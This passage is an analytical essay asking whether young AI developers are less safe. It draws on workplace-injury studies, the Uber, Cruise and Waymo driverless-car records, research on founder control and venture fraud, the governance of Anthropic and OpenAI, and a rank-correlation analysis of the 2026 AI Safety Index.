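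A frontier developer with more than $100 billion in hand looks more like one of Rose's large airlines, for which profits made little difference to safety. But size may not protect it if it has borrowed heavily or promised to spend far more than it has. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2016 study by Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw, who found more injuries at companies with weak cash flow or growing debts.

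### What Oregon's young companies had to lose

If neglecting safety helps a company survive, pressure to grow should make the neglect worse, because careless companies will outlast careful ones. The Oregon study of injuries and survival seems to support this. According to Fisher College of Business, organizations with injury claims survived up to 56% longer than those without. The college counted a company as surviving if it kept operating under a new owner.

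But large, old companies gained most from neglect. Among companies with more than 100 employees, those with claims were more likely to survive than similar companies without them, unless the claims cost more than about $9 million in a quarter. Companies with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing. Expensive claims were more likely to hurt the survival chances of young, small or fast-growing companies. The researchers concluded that these companies had more reason to protect their workers but probably less money to do it.

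This counts against the idea that a growing company can safely ignore injuries until it is bigger. It does not show that young companies were more careful, since a company may fail to act in its own interest. Injured workers can also claim compensation, which raises their employer's costs, whereas a young AI developer may never have to pay if its model helps a criminal attack a stranger.

Exposure could also distort the Oregon result, because a company that operates longer has more time for someone to get hurt. Suppose every company has a 10% chance of a serious injury each year, however careful it is. A company that closes after two years has a 19% chance of having a claim, while one that lasts twenty years has an 88% chance. Companies with claims would then outlive companies without them, on average, even if injuries had no effect on survival. Comparing companies quarter by quarter reduces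 this problem, and the researchers measured the cost of claims by quarter.

Strong demand can raise both injuries and a company's chances of survival, and it is harder to rule out as an explanation. The researchers adjusted for growth, staff turnover and output per worker, but they measured some of these only indirectly. *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* reports that the organizations with the best odds of survival gained the most from being unsafe, which is also what we would expect if demand explained the result.

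### Uber

Driverless-car developers are the closest test case for frontier AI companies. They build AI systems that can kill bystanders, and American regulators require them to report crashes. Uber began developing driverless cars in 2015. On 18 March 2018, one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reported its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, its design ruled out emergency braking. Uber had turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking for tests. This left braking to the operator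 behind the wheel, who was looking down at a phone streaming a television show.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" for failures that contributed to the crash. It also faulted Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber's driverless unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The unit banned operators from using phones and had cameras inside the cars, but supervisors rarely checked the video unless someone had reported a problem. In less than a year, these checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. The NTSB found no evidence that Uber had ever checked this operator's video.

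The liability of newness predicts these gaps in a three-year-old unit. But Uber had also removed a safeguard. Until the autumn of 2017 each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record how the software behaved. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators that a new tablet had made the recording easier and that the change let it run more test cars. Fortune (2019) notes that other developers, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

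This is unusually direct evidence that a company gave up a safety measure to expand. Uber may also have been working to a deadline. The New York Times reported soon after the crash that the unit had hoped to offer a driverless service in Arizona by the end of 2018.

Uber's changes after the crash suggest that it could have tested more safely all along. When it resumed testing on public roads nine months later, it again put two people in each car, limited speeds to 25 miles per hour and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on. Its engineers had changed the frequency of Uber's radar so that the two systems no longer interfered with each other. In a simulation, newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. Uber had also hired an experienced safety manager to run a separate safety department. But it expected a full safety management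 system to take four or five years to build, and it sold the unit in late 2020, before that time had passed. A company can therefore add a second operator almost at once, but it needs years to build the routines that would have shown Uber the risk of removing one.

### Cruise

Cruise started in 2013, and General Motors bought it in 2016. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

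The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later, alleging that the company had not told the agency about the dragging. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's findings with another California regulator. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors.

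They found that more than 100 employees knew the car had dragged the pedestrian before Cruise met regulators on 3 October. Staff at those meetings played or tried to play a video of the dragging, but never mentioned it aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly. Senior managers were preoccupied with correcting news reports that wrongly blamed Cruise for the first collision, and they showed journalists a video that stopped before their own car hit the pedestrian.

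Quinn Emanuel did not conclude that Cruise had meant to deceive regulators. It noted that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) received the full video within hours. But the firm worked for Cruise and its owner and did not interview regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had given NHTSA a false report about the crash, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

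Fortune (2024) reports that the lawyers blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. In a statement, Cruise acknowledged the finding that it had misunderstood what regulators required. According to CarScoops, nine senior figures left, including the chief executive and co-founder, Kyle Vogt, and the company cut 24% of its staff. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

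GM wanted Cruise to bring in $1 billion of revenue in 2025, and Cruise was expanding into several cities, so it had a strong reason to protect its permit by minimizing bad news. Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise told regulators and expressly left the safety of the cars and the company's safety processes to engineers. Its findings are good evidence of a defensive culture, but they don't establish that pressure to expand caused the crash, which began with a human driver in another car.

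### Waymo

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and became a separate company under Alphabet in 2016. It has by far the largest public record of driverless travel in the United States. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

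Waymo carried out the analysis, and the result depends partly on which human drivers count as comparable, but a difference that large over that distance is unlikely to be luck. There is too little mileage to compare death rates precisely. Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 270 million miles.

Some of Waymo's other problems have continued after it tried to fix them. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 3,900 cars because some had driven past closure signs into freeway construction zones in April and May, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. It temporarily restricted freeway driving. In November, after more cars entered construction zones, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped using freeways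 nationwide.

Waymo then filed two more recalls covering its entire fleet of 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already updated the software. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, but one collision led to the recall over hand signals.

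Waymo's trouble with school buses may be the more worrying example. The company updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reports that most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, and NHTSA is investigating whether the fix failed. Federal investigators are also examining a January crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

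These events are consistent with the injury analysis. A car can be much safer than a human driver on ordinary streets and still behave badly in situations it rarely encounters. Average crash rates are a poor measure of how it handles those situations, which become more common as a company enters new cities and starts using faster roads. Waymo's fleet grew by about 15% between the June and November recalls.

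### Patience, money and age

Waymo is the oldest of the three developers and has the strongest record, but the three also differ in their owners, deadlines and safety staff.

| | Uber's driverless unit | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3 at its 2018 crash | 10 at its 2023 crash | 17 in 2026, including its years inside Google |
| Parent company | Uber, then 9 years old | GM, then 115 years old | Alphabet, owner of 28-year-old Google |
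| Deadlines | Reported goal of a driverless service by the end of 2018 | $1 billion of revenue in 2025 | A million rides a week by the end of 2026 |
| Funding | A parent that was losing billions of dollars a year | GM and outside investors | Alphabet and outside investors |
| Safety organization | No safety division or formal safety plan | Safety and crisis teams that coordinated poorly after the crash | A safety research team that publishes crash analyses |

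The age of the parent company explains little. GM had been making cars for more than a century, but Cruise still mishandled its crash. Money is not enough either, since GM spent billions on Cruise. Uber was losing money, but it could still afford more than 1,000 employees and could have kept a second person in each car.

Comparing companies at the same age helps separate the effects of youth from those of haste. Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo, turned ten in 2019, when it was giving a limited number of rides without a driver near Phoenix. It opened its driverless service there to the general public in October 2020. At ten, Cruise was running hundreds of driverless cars in San Francisco and expanding elsewhere. Waymo was willing to stay small for longer, and Alphabet was willing to fund it while it did.

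One early decision illustrates how that patience benefited safety. Around 2013, Google was testing a system that drove on highways while a human supervised, much like the product Tesla later sold as Autopilot. John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive at the time, told reporters in 2017 that cameras had caught employees napping, putting on makeup and using their phones at high speed. Google gave up on the idea and concentrated on cars that needed no supervision, whereas a company that needed revenue might have added a warning chime and sold the system anyway. Google had identified the danger of inattentive supervisors about five years before it led to Herzberg's death.

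However, patience and experience are hard to separate, because a patient company has more time to learn. Waymo's engineers have had 17 years to find and correct mistakes, and some of the difference between 2018 and 2026 must come from better technology, which every developer can use. Rose found that airlines with more flying experience had far fewer incidents, which makes it more plausible that experience explains part of the difference. Cruise might also have improved if it had survived another seven years.

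With so few companies to compare, luck also affects how their safety records look. Uber had its fatal crash after about three million miles of testing. At the average American road death rate, the chance of a death in that distance is about 4%, so the crash alone is only modest evidence that Uber's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. In April 2023 Cruise said its cars had been in 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles, but six months later it had lost its permit. If a Waymo car had killed someone in 2018, people might now say that Google's wealth had made Waymo careless.

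Competition is another possible explanation, since race models predict that a company with a comfortable lead will take fewer risks. Waymo led for most of this period, and two of its rivals, Uber and Cruise, dropped out. But Waymo was most cautious while both were still trying to catch up, which suggests that its owner's willingness to wait mattered as well as its lead.

On balance, patient funding explains Waymo's record better than age alone, although three companies are too few to be sure. Waymo's funders may also be becoming less patient. In late 2025, Waymo said it aimed to provide a million rides a week by the end of 2026, and Fortune put its weekly rides at a little over half a million in November. Each closed freeway makes the target harder to reach. If the research on profit forecasts applies here, the risk will be greatest when Waymo is just short of its goal, and regulators should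 examine its decisions most closely then.

Alphabet has as much money for Google DeepMind as for Waymo, but it may be less willing to wait for DeepMind's products, because a late AI model could threaten its search business, unlike a late robotaxi.

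## Whether founder control makes violations more likely

Start-ups whose founders control the board face accusations of fraud more often than other start-ups do. The evidence that founder control also endangers the public is much weaker. Founders who can ignore their investors can either rush a product out or hold it back. Alphabet's two founders hold most of its votes, which probably helped the company keep funding Waymo through years when impatient shareholders might have shut Waymo down.

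### How founders keep control

In a private company, control of the board matters most. The board hires and fires the chief executive, sets pay and approves the biggest decisions. Investors often negotiate the right to veto particular steps, such as a sale of the company, but a veto can only block a step. Whoever controls the board also decides what to do in situations the contracts don't cover.

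Founders became less likely to give up control of the board early. Research cited in *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that venture investors controlled the board after the second round of funding at 60% of start-ups in 2003, but at only 25% in 2013. Money had become plentiful and starting a company cheaper, so founders could bargain harder.

A lawsuit against the payments company Bolt, once valued at $11 billion, alleged that its founder, Ryan Breslow, borrowed $30 million against the company's assets, failed to repay it, and removed directors who tried to protect the company. Bolt and Breslow settled in 2024 on terms that included repayment.

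Founders who keep control of a company after it goes public usually do so through dual-class shares, which give them more votes per share than other investors. If the founders' shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, founders who own 10% of the company hold about 53% of the votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

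A company can also issue its founders a special share that carries votes but no claim on profits. The founders could then sell or give away nearly all their other shares without losing control.

### Why control can cut either way

Founders who own 10% of a company bear only a tenth of what their decisions cost its shareholders. Suppose a rushed release would cost shareholders $5 billion on average, because of the risk of a disaster, but the founder would pay $1 billion for the glory of being first. The founder's share of the loss is only $500 million, so the founder goes ahead with the release, while a founder who owned the whole company would wait because they would bear the full $5 billion.

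Now suppose that a delay would cost shareholders $5 billion in lost sales, and that the founder would pay $1 billion to spare strangers the risk of an early release. A founder who owns 10% of the company would order the delay, because their share of the loss is only $500 million, but would not if they owned the whole company. Founders who have control without much ownership bear little of the financial loss from following their own preferences, whether reckless or cautious. Outside shareholders with the power to overrule the founder would prevent the rushed release in the first example and the delay in this one.

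Shareholders don't always want speed, however. In 2024 some of them asked Meta to set targets for protecting children on its platforms and report its progress. By the sponsor's count, most of the votes outside management's control favored the proposal. It failed because Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, holds about 61% of the votes.

### Fraud at venture-backed companies

Dyck and colleagues searched court records, regulators' announcements and news reports for fraud allegations against venture-backed American start-ups founded in 2000 or later. They found 614 cases, which rose to 654 in a revised version of the study. Half of the original 614 companies had raised more than $47 million by the time the alleged fraud came to light. The researchers included some dismissed lawsuits because judges often dismiss suits on procedural grounds without deciding whether the claims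 are true. The study therefore measures allegations, many of them unproven.

Among start-ups that had raised at least $10 million, 1.85% had a known fraud case. The share of venture-backed companies committing fraud at any one time rose from 0.11% in 2003 to 0.67% in 2021. Stricter enforcement probably doesn't explain the rise, since fraud became less common over the same period among public companies and companies owned by private-equity firms.

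Private companies can hide fraud for years, which makes detection bias a serious problem. To reduce it, the study compared companies that had just gone public, which must all publish detailed accounts and are watched closely by law firms looking for reasons to sue. Within two years of going public, venture-backed companies were 4.4 percentage points more likely to face a shareholder class action than companies without venture backing of similar size and growth in the same industry and year. That gap is 54% of the average rate, which implies an average of about 8%.

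The link between venture funding and fraud held when Dyck and colleagues used the supply of venture capital near each company at its founding to predict whether it would get funding. This suggests that venture funding itself makes fraud more likely, and that the link isn't just a result of investors choosing companies that are prone to fraud.

In one study of venture-backed companies, fraud was 88% more likely to begin when founders controlled the board than when investors controlled it or the two sides shared control. The study followed each company from its founding until a fraud began or the company closed, went public or was sold. It adjusted for size, valuation and secrecy, all of which affect the chance of getting caught.

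The 88% increase starts from a low rate. If one in 50 start-ups without founder control had a known fraud, about one in 27 with founder control would.

The most persuasive test compares each company with itself. Many start-ups have a founder-controlled board in some years and not in others, and fraud was still more likely to begin in the years of founder control. Factors that stay the same from year to year, such as a dishonest founder who never leaves or unusual scrutiny of the company, can't explain this pattern. But founders can demand more control when business is booming, which is also when they may have promised growth that they can't deliver. The pressure to keep those promises could cause some of the fraud that seems to come from founder control.

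Other signs of weak investor oversight went with more fraud. Fraud was 22% more likely when investors owned 10% less of a company, and 8.4% more likely with each additional investor. Having more investors may weaken oversight because monitoring becomes "everyone's job and no one's job", as the researchers wrote in a summary for ECGI, a corporate governance institute.

Governance predicted fraud 5.6 times as well as founders' personal characteristics did. Once the researchers accounted for governance, a founder's age, gender and education made no difference. Having a single founder, or one who had started a company before, mattered only slightly. These results show that investors can't identify a future fraudster from a résumé. They also seem to count against the idea that a company's safety depends on who founded it, but a founder's purpose could still matter, because age and education are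 poor guides to honesty and the study didn't measure what founders wanted to achieve.

Start-ups that first raised money during a boom were also more likely to commit fraud later. A one-standard-deviation rise in the valuations of young companies in the same industry was associated with a 27% higher fraud rate. Investors competing for deals ask fewer questions and give founders better terms. Anthropic first raised money in 2021 and xAI in 2023, when investors were competing fiercely for such companies, so both belong to the riskier group on this measure.

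Reputation seems to be a weak check on founders. Those accused of fraud later started as many new venture-backed companies as similar founders who had not been accused.

### Why fraud is a poor guide to safety

The study covers fraud against investors, which is different from poor safety. It leaves out bribery, labor violations and personal misconduct unless someone also alleged fraud. Theranos is in the data because Elizabeth Holmes misled investors, and it would be there even if no patient had ever used its blood tests. A company that told its investors the truth about a dangerous product would not appear.

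A founder who can hide false sales figures from a weak board could also hide the results of a failed safety test. In both cases, the company needs someone who can see the evidence and doesn't answer to the founder.

But investors may have less reason to prevent accidents than fraud. Fraud takes their money, while an accident that hurts strangers may cost a venture fund very little. A board that investors control might catch false sales figures and still vote to release a product before its tests were finished. The 88% figure therefore can't be applied to safety, where founder control could even have the opposite effect.

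Pollution is a closer comparison because, like an AI accident, it mostly harms people outside the company. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2020) studied the greenhouse gas emissions of American companies from 2007 to 2016. Private companies without venture capital or private-equity backing were less likely than public companies to pollute and to pay environmental penalties. Private companies with such backing were no cleaner than public ones. Founders or their families often control the private companies without such backing, so these results suggest that investors can make a company more willing to harm outsiders.

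However, Shive and Forster also found that among public companies, emissions were lower where mutual funds owned more of the stock and where boards were larger, which they took as a sign that oversight helps. The two findings are compatible if the kind of investor matters. A mutual fund owns shares in hundreds of companies for many years and may have clients who dislike pollution, while a venture fund has about a decade to find one enormous success. These findings may not carry over to AI, because greenhouse gases are a routine by-product that companies can measure, unlike the rare disasters people fear from AI.

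### Listed companies with unequal votes

Most research on dual-class shares asks whether they hurt investors. Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick (2010) found that American dual-class companies were worth more when insiders owned a larger share of the profits, and less when they held more of the votes. Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie (2009) found that as the gap between insiders' votes and their share of the profits widened, chief executives were paid more and companies more often made acquisitions that lowered their value. Both results fit the example of the founder who owns 10%, since a wide gap lets insiders do what they want at other people's expense.

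Data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, reported by Lichtenberg, seem to support founder control. Since 1980, technology companies that went public with dual-class shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed theirs by 2.4 points. But the founders of the most promising companies can insist on keeping control, so strong prospects may explain both the control and the returns.

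Founder control may also become less useful as a company ages. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that dual-class companies tended to start out with higher valuations than similar single-class companies but lost that advantage over time. A founder's vision may become less valuable, while the founder's extra votes usually remain. If safety followed the same pattern, founder control would be a bigger worry at Meta and Alphabet than at younger developers.

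None of these studies measured harm to the public. Their most useful lesson for safety is that insiders with many votes and little ownership act on their own preferences, which seem to include higher pay and prestigious acquisitions. A founder with unusual preferences, such as a strong fear of AI disasters, might use the same freedom differently.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes while the company was private. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company was preparing to give them some, to help protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. Anthropic's prospectus describes the resulting arrangement, which depends on two special shares with no claim on profits.

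The first, the Class F share, belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of three of the seven directors. The second, the Class T share, belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust elects the other four directors. Members of the public who buy shares hold the remaining 49.9% of the general vote, and partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting stock.

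The founders' share of the votes far exceeds their share of the company. Lichtenberg's share counts imply that the seven together own about 10% of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and 50.1% of the votes. They would then lose very little from a decision that cost shareholders a lot of money, so their judgment about AI would matter even more than the founder's did in the earlier example.

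No single founder has this power. If a majority of the seven can't agree, their votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's. The arrangement ends once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, control could become more concentrated as founders leave. If only three were left, two of them could decide a majority of the votes.

The Trust is supposed to check the founders' control. It has four of the seven directors, so it could in principle assemble a board that would dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. But one of those four is a "designated" director, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report, and without that seat the Trust has only three directors and no majority. If the Trust wants to appoint the designated director, or remove one who has done nothing wrong, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision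 to a vote of Anthropic's employees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of the seven founders, sits on that committee.

The Trust has also been slow to fill its board seats. One of its four directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by others. The charter that applied before the offering, examined in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), let the chief executive break a tie. The Trust therefore lacked a working majority for months, which it could have fixed by filling the seat.

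Critics have long suspected that others could overrule the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before Anthropic published the trust agreement, pointed out that stockholders could apparently change or abolish the Trust, on terms that Anthropic had not made public. Mowshowitz reads the later prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. If he is right, the Trust could restrain the founders only if they had lost the employees' support.

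Outside investors would find it hard to defend the Trust in court. Shareholders can enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep that stake until the case ends (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, such a stake could cost on the order of $100 billion. The trustees can also enforce the agreement, as can the company and the founders' group, but those two are the Trust's most likely opponents.

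The trustees would also have to rely on others to tell them whether a model was dangerous, and most of the people who would know work for Anthropic. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the lawyers who designed the Trust described it as a group of "experts in AI and ethics", but none of its four members in October 2026 had made a career in AI research. They were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, all distinguished and hard to intimidate. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy.

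Some limits on the Trust are reasonable. Its trustees choose their own successors, so without an outside check five people could take over a trillion-dollar company and answer to nobody. The founders may also understand the dangers of AI better than the trustees do. But in that case the founders' judgment is the public's main protection, and the Trust adds less protection than people would expect from its four seats.

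### Who controls the other developers

OpenAI has no equivalent of the founders' share. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general confirmed this power and gave the Foundation's safety committee the authority to halt a release.

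The Foundation is less independent than this suggests. It owns 26% of the company, so unlike Anthropic's trustees it gains when OpenAI makes more money. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board, so they oversee the same decisions that the Foundation is supposed to check. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce the problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. The agreement might not last. One expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the structure if it made it hard to go public at a good price.

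At the older companies, founders hold most of the votes. Zuckerberg has 61% of the votes at Meta with about 13% of the stock. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet, although neither has run the company since 2019. Elon Musk had about 79% of SpaceX's votes and 42% of its equity before SpaceX bought xAI.

DeepMind's founders have less control than any of these. They spent years asking Google for a legal structure that would make the laboratory more independent, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down. Founders who sell their company can no longer protect its original purpose, even if they sincerely believed in it.

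| Developer | Founded | Who chooses most of the board |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1998 | Page and Brin, through their votes at Alphabet |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | 2002 (xAI 2023) | Musk |
| Meta | 2004 | Zuckerberg |
| OpenAI | 2015 | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | 2021 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, with limits on one seat |

Dyck and colleagues measured founders' control of the board. On paper, the founders of the three older companies have that control and those of OpenAI and Anthropic do not, which is the reverse of what the case against young companies predicts. If formal control of the board made AI developers careless, Meta would be a greater worry than Anthropic. The comparison would be misleading, though, if the younger companies' boards couldn't use their power against a determined founder, which one of them has tried to do.

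### The OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the company's chief executive and one of its founders, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. At the time, a nonprofit board controlled the whole company. Altman owned no stock in OpenAI and investors had no votes, so the directors could remove him without shareholder approval.

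The OpenAI board's decision to remove Altman lasted four days. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman. Altman returned as chief executive, and three of those four directors left the board.

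The directors lost the dispute even though they had the legal right to act. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated for a new board and, according to OpenAI's summary, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its broad discretion.

The board also made mistakes that a better-prepared one could avoid. It gave Microsoft almost no warning and never gave employees a specific example of what Altman had done wrong. Employees also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If the board had given a clear explanation and had a respected successor ready, it might have kept more of the staff's support.

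The episode is an imperfect test of safety oversight, because safety was not the stated reason for the firing. WilmerHale attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as a cause. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If that is right, the loss of trust affected safety even if no dangerous model was at issue, since a board can't judge risks when it doubts what the chief executive tells it. A board might also meet less resistance when trying to stop a single release than when trying to remove a popular leader.

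Founders with far more formal power than Sam Altman had at OpenAI have lost similar fights. In 2017 Travis Kalanick and his allies held most of the votes at Uber, but he resigned as chief executive when five major investors demanded it. Adam Neumann controlled WeWork's votes in 2019 and still had to step down, because the company was running out of cash and its largest investor wanted him gone. At all three companies, the winning side had the support of people whose money or work the company could not do without. At Uber and WeWork they were investors who wanted the founder out, and at OpenAI they were employees and an investor who wanted Altman back.

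Anthropic's founders are therefore safer from investors than Kalanick or Neumann was, partly because of their votes and partly because the company has enough cash that no investor could soon force a change by withholding money. Its computing commitments could weaken that position if growth slowed.

But the Trust's directors would face much the same problem as OpenAI's board did. If they dismissed Amodei, thousands of employees would have to decide whether to stay. Anthropic has given those employees a formal say over the Trust's decisive seat, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to influence their board. Many Anthropic employees joined because they cared about safety, and they might support trustees who could show that a founder had hidden a danger. But many also own stock that would fall in value if the company stopped releasing its best models. A director who wanted to halt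 a release over the founders' objections would need to persuade employees that the danger justified the financial loss.

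## How AI developers of different ages compare

Two young companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, get the best safety grades in the industry, but the three youngest developers get the worst. In a 2026 index of nine developers, older companies score somewhat higher on average, but that pattern depends on a few companies. Two larger studies find no link between age and safety scores. Legal records are mixed too. Several American states have sued OpenAI, but Meta, which is 11 years older, has faced the largest bills over harm to children.

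### How the 2026 index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on their safety practice. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, lets outsiders test them before release and protects whistleblowers. They relied mainly on company documents, research papers, news reports and test results, and also sent each company a survey.

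Seven AI researchers and governance experts then graded the companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Existential safety means a company's plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Reviewers graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. Letter grades convert to numbers from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, with about 0.3 added for a plus or subtracted for a minus. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

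The reviewers graded companies against a fixed standard rather than against each other. Anthropic's C+ was the highest overall grade. In existential safety, no company got higher than a D+, and six got an F. Meta and Alibaba, both older companies, were among the six, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation.

### Age and score

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if they are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table ranks the nine developers by the age of their parent company and by their score. The three companies founded in 2023 tie for 7th to 9th place by age, so each gets the average rank of 8.

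| Developer | Score | Age rank (oldest = 1) | Score rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 6 | 1 | 25 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 8 | 9 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 52. For nine companies, the correlation is 1 − 6 × 52 / (9 × (9² − 1)), or 0.57. Adjusting for the tie lowers it to 0.56. Older companies therefore tend to score higher.

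If age and score were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would occur about 12% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%, which, with only nine companies, would require a correlation of about 0.7. Small changes to the calculation also change the result a great deal.

| Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|
| All nine developers | 0.56 |
| Without Anthropic | 0.73 |
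| Without the three companies founded in 2023 | −0.43 |
| American companies only | 0.10 |
| DeepMind dated from its own founding in 2010 | 0.49 |
| xAI dated from SpaceX's founding in 2002 | 0.31 |
| Previous edition of the index (eight companies) | −0.08 |

Leaving out Anthropic makes the case against young companies look much stronger, but the only reason to do so is that Anthropic doesn't fit the pattern. The pattern depends on the three companies founded in 2023, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and reverses without them. DeepSeek and Mistral differ from the leading developers in wealth and country as well as age. Among the five American companies, age and score are almost unrelated.

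xAI's age is also open to dispute now that SpaceX owns it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* already calls it "SpaceXAI (formerly xAI)". Since the main calculation dates DeepMind by its owner, it would be consistent to date xAI by its owner too, which cuts the correlation to 0.31. But Google has owned DeepMind for 12 years, while SpaceX had owned xAI for only four months when the institute stopped collecting evidence. xAI had also written its safety framework before the purchase. The 2023 date is probably a better guide to the conduct that the reviewers graded.

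The strongest reason to doubt an effect of age is that the previous edition of the index showed no link with it. In December 2025, the institute's reviewers placed xAI fourth, Meta sixth and Alibaba last out of eight (Fortune, 2025). Seven months later, Meta had risen to fourth, xAI had fallen to seventh, and Mistral had joined the index in last place. Adding Mistral accounts for about a quarter of the change in the correlation with age. The companies' ages had barely changed, so a stable effect of age should not have appeared so suddenly.

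The younger companies differed widely in the 2026 scores, taking both the top two places and the bottom three. The top two, Anthropic and OpenAI, both began with a safety mission, which is roughly what we would expect if a founding purpose could make up for youth. They are also the richest of the younger companies that started independently, and wealth makes it easier to pay for testing. But wealth seems not to be the full explanation, because xAI had raised billions of dollars and the reviewers still found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

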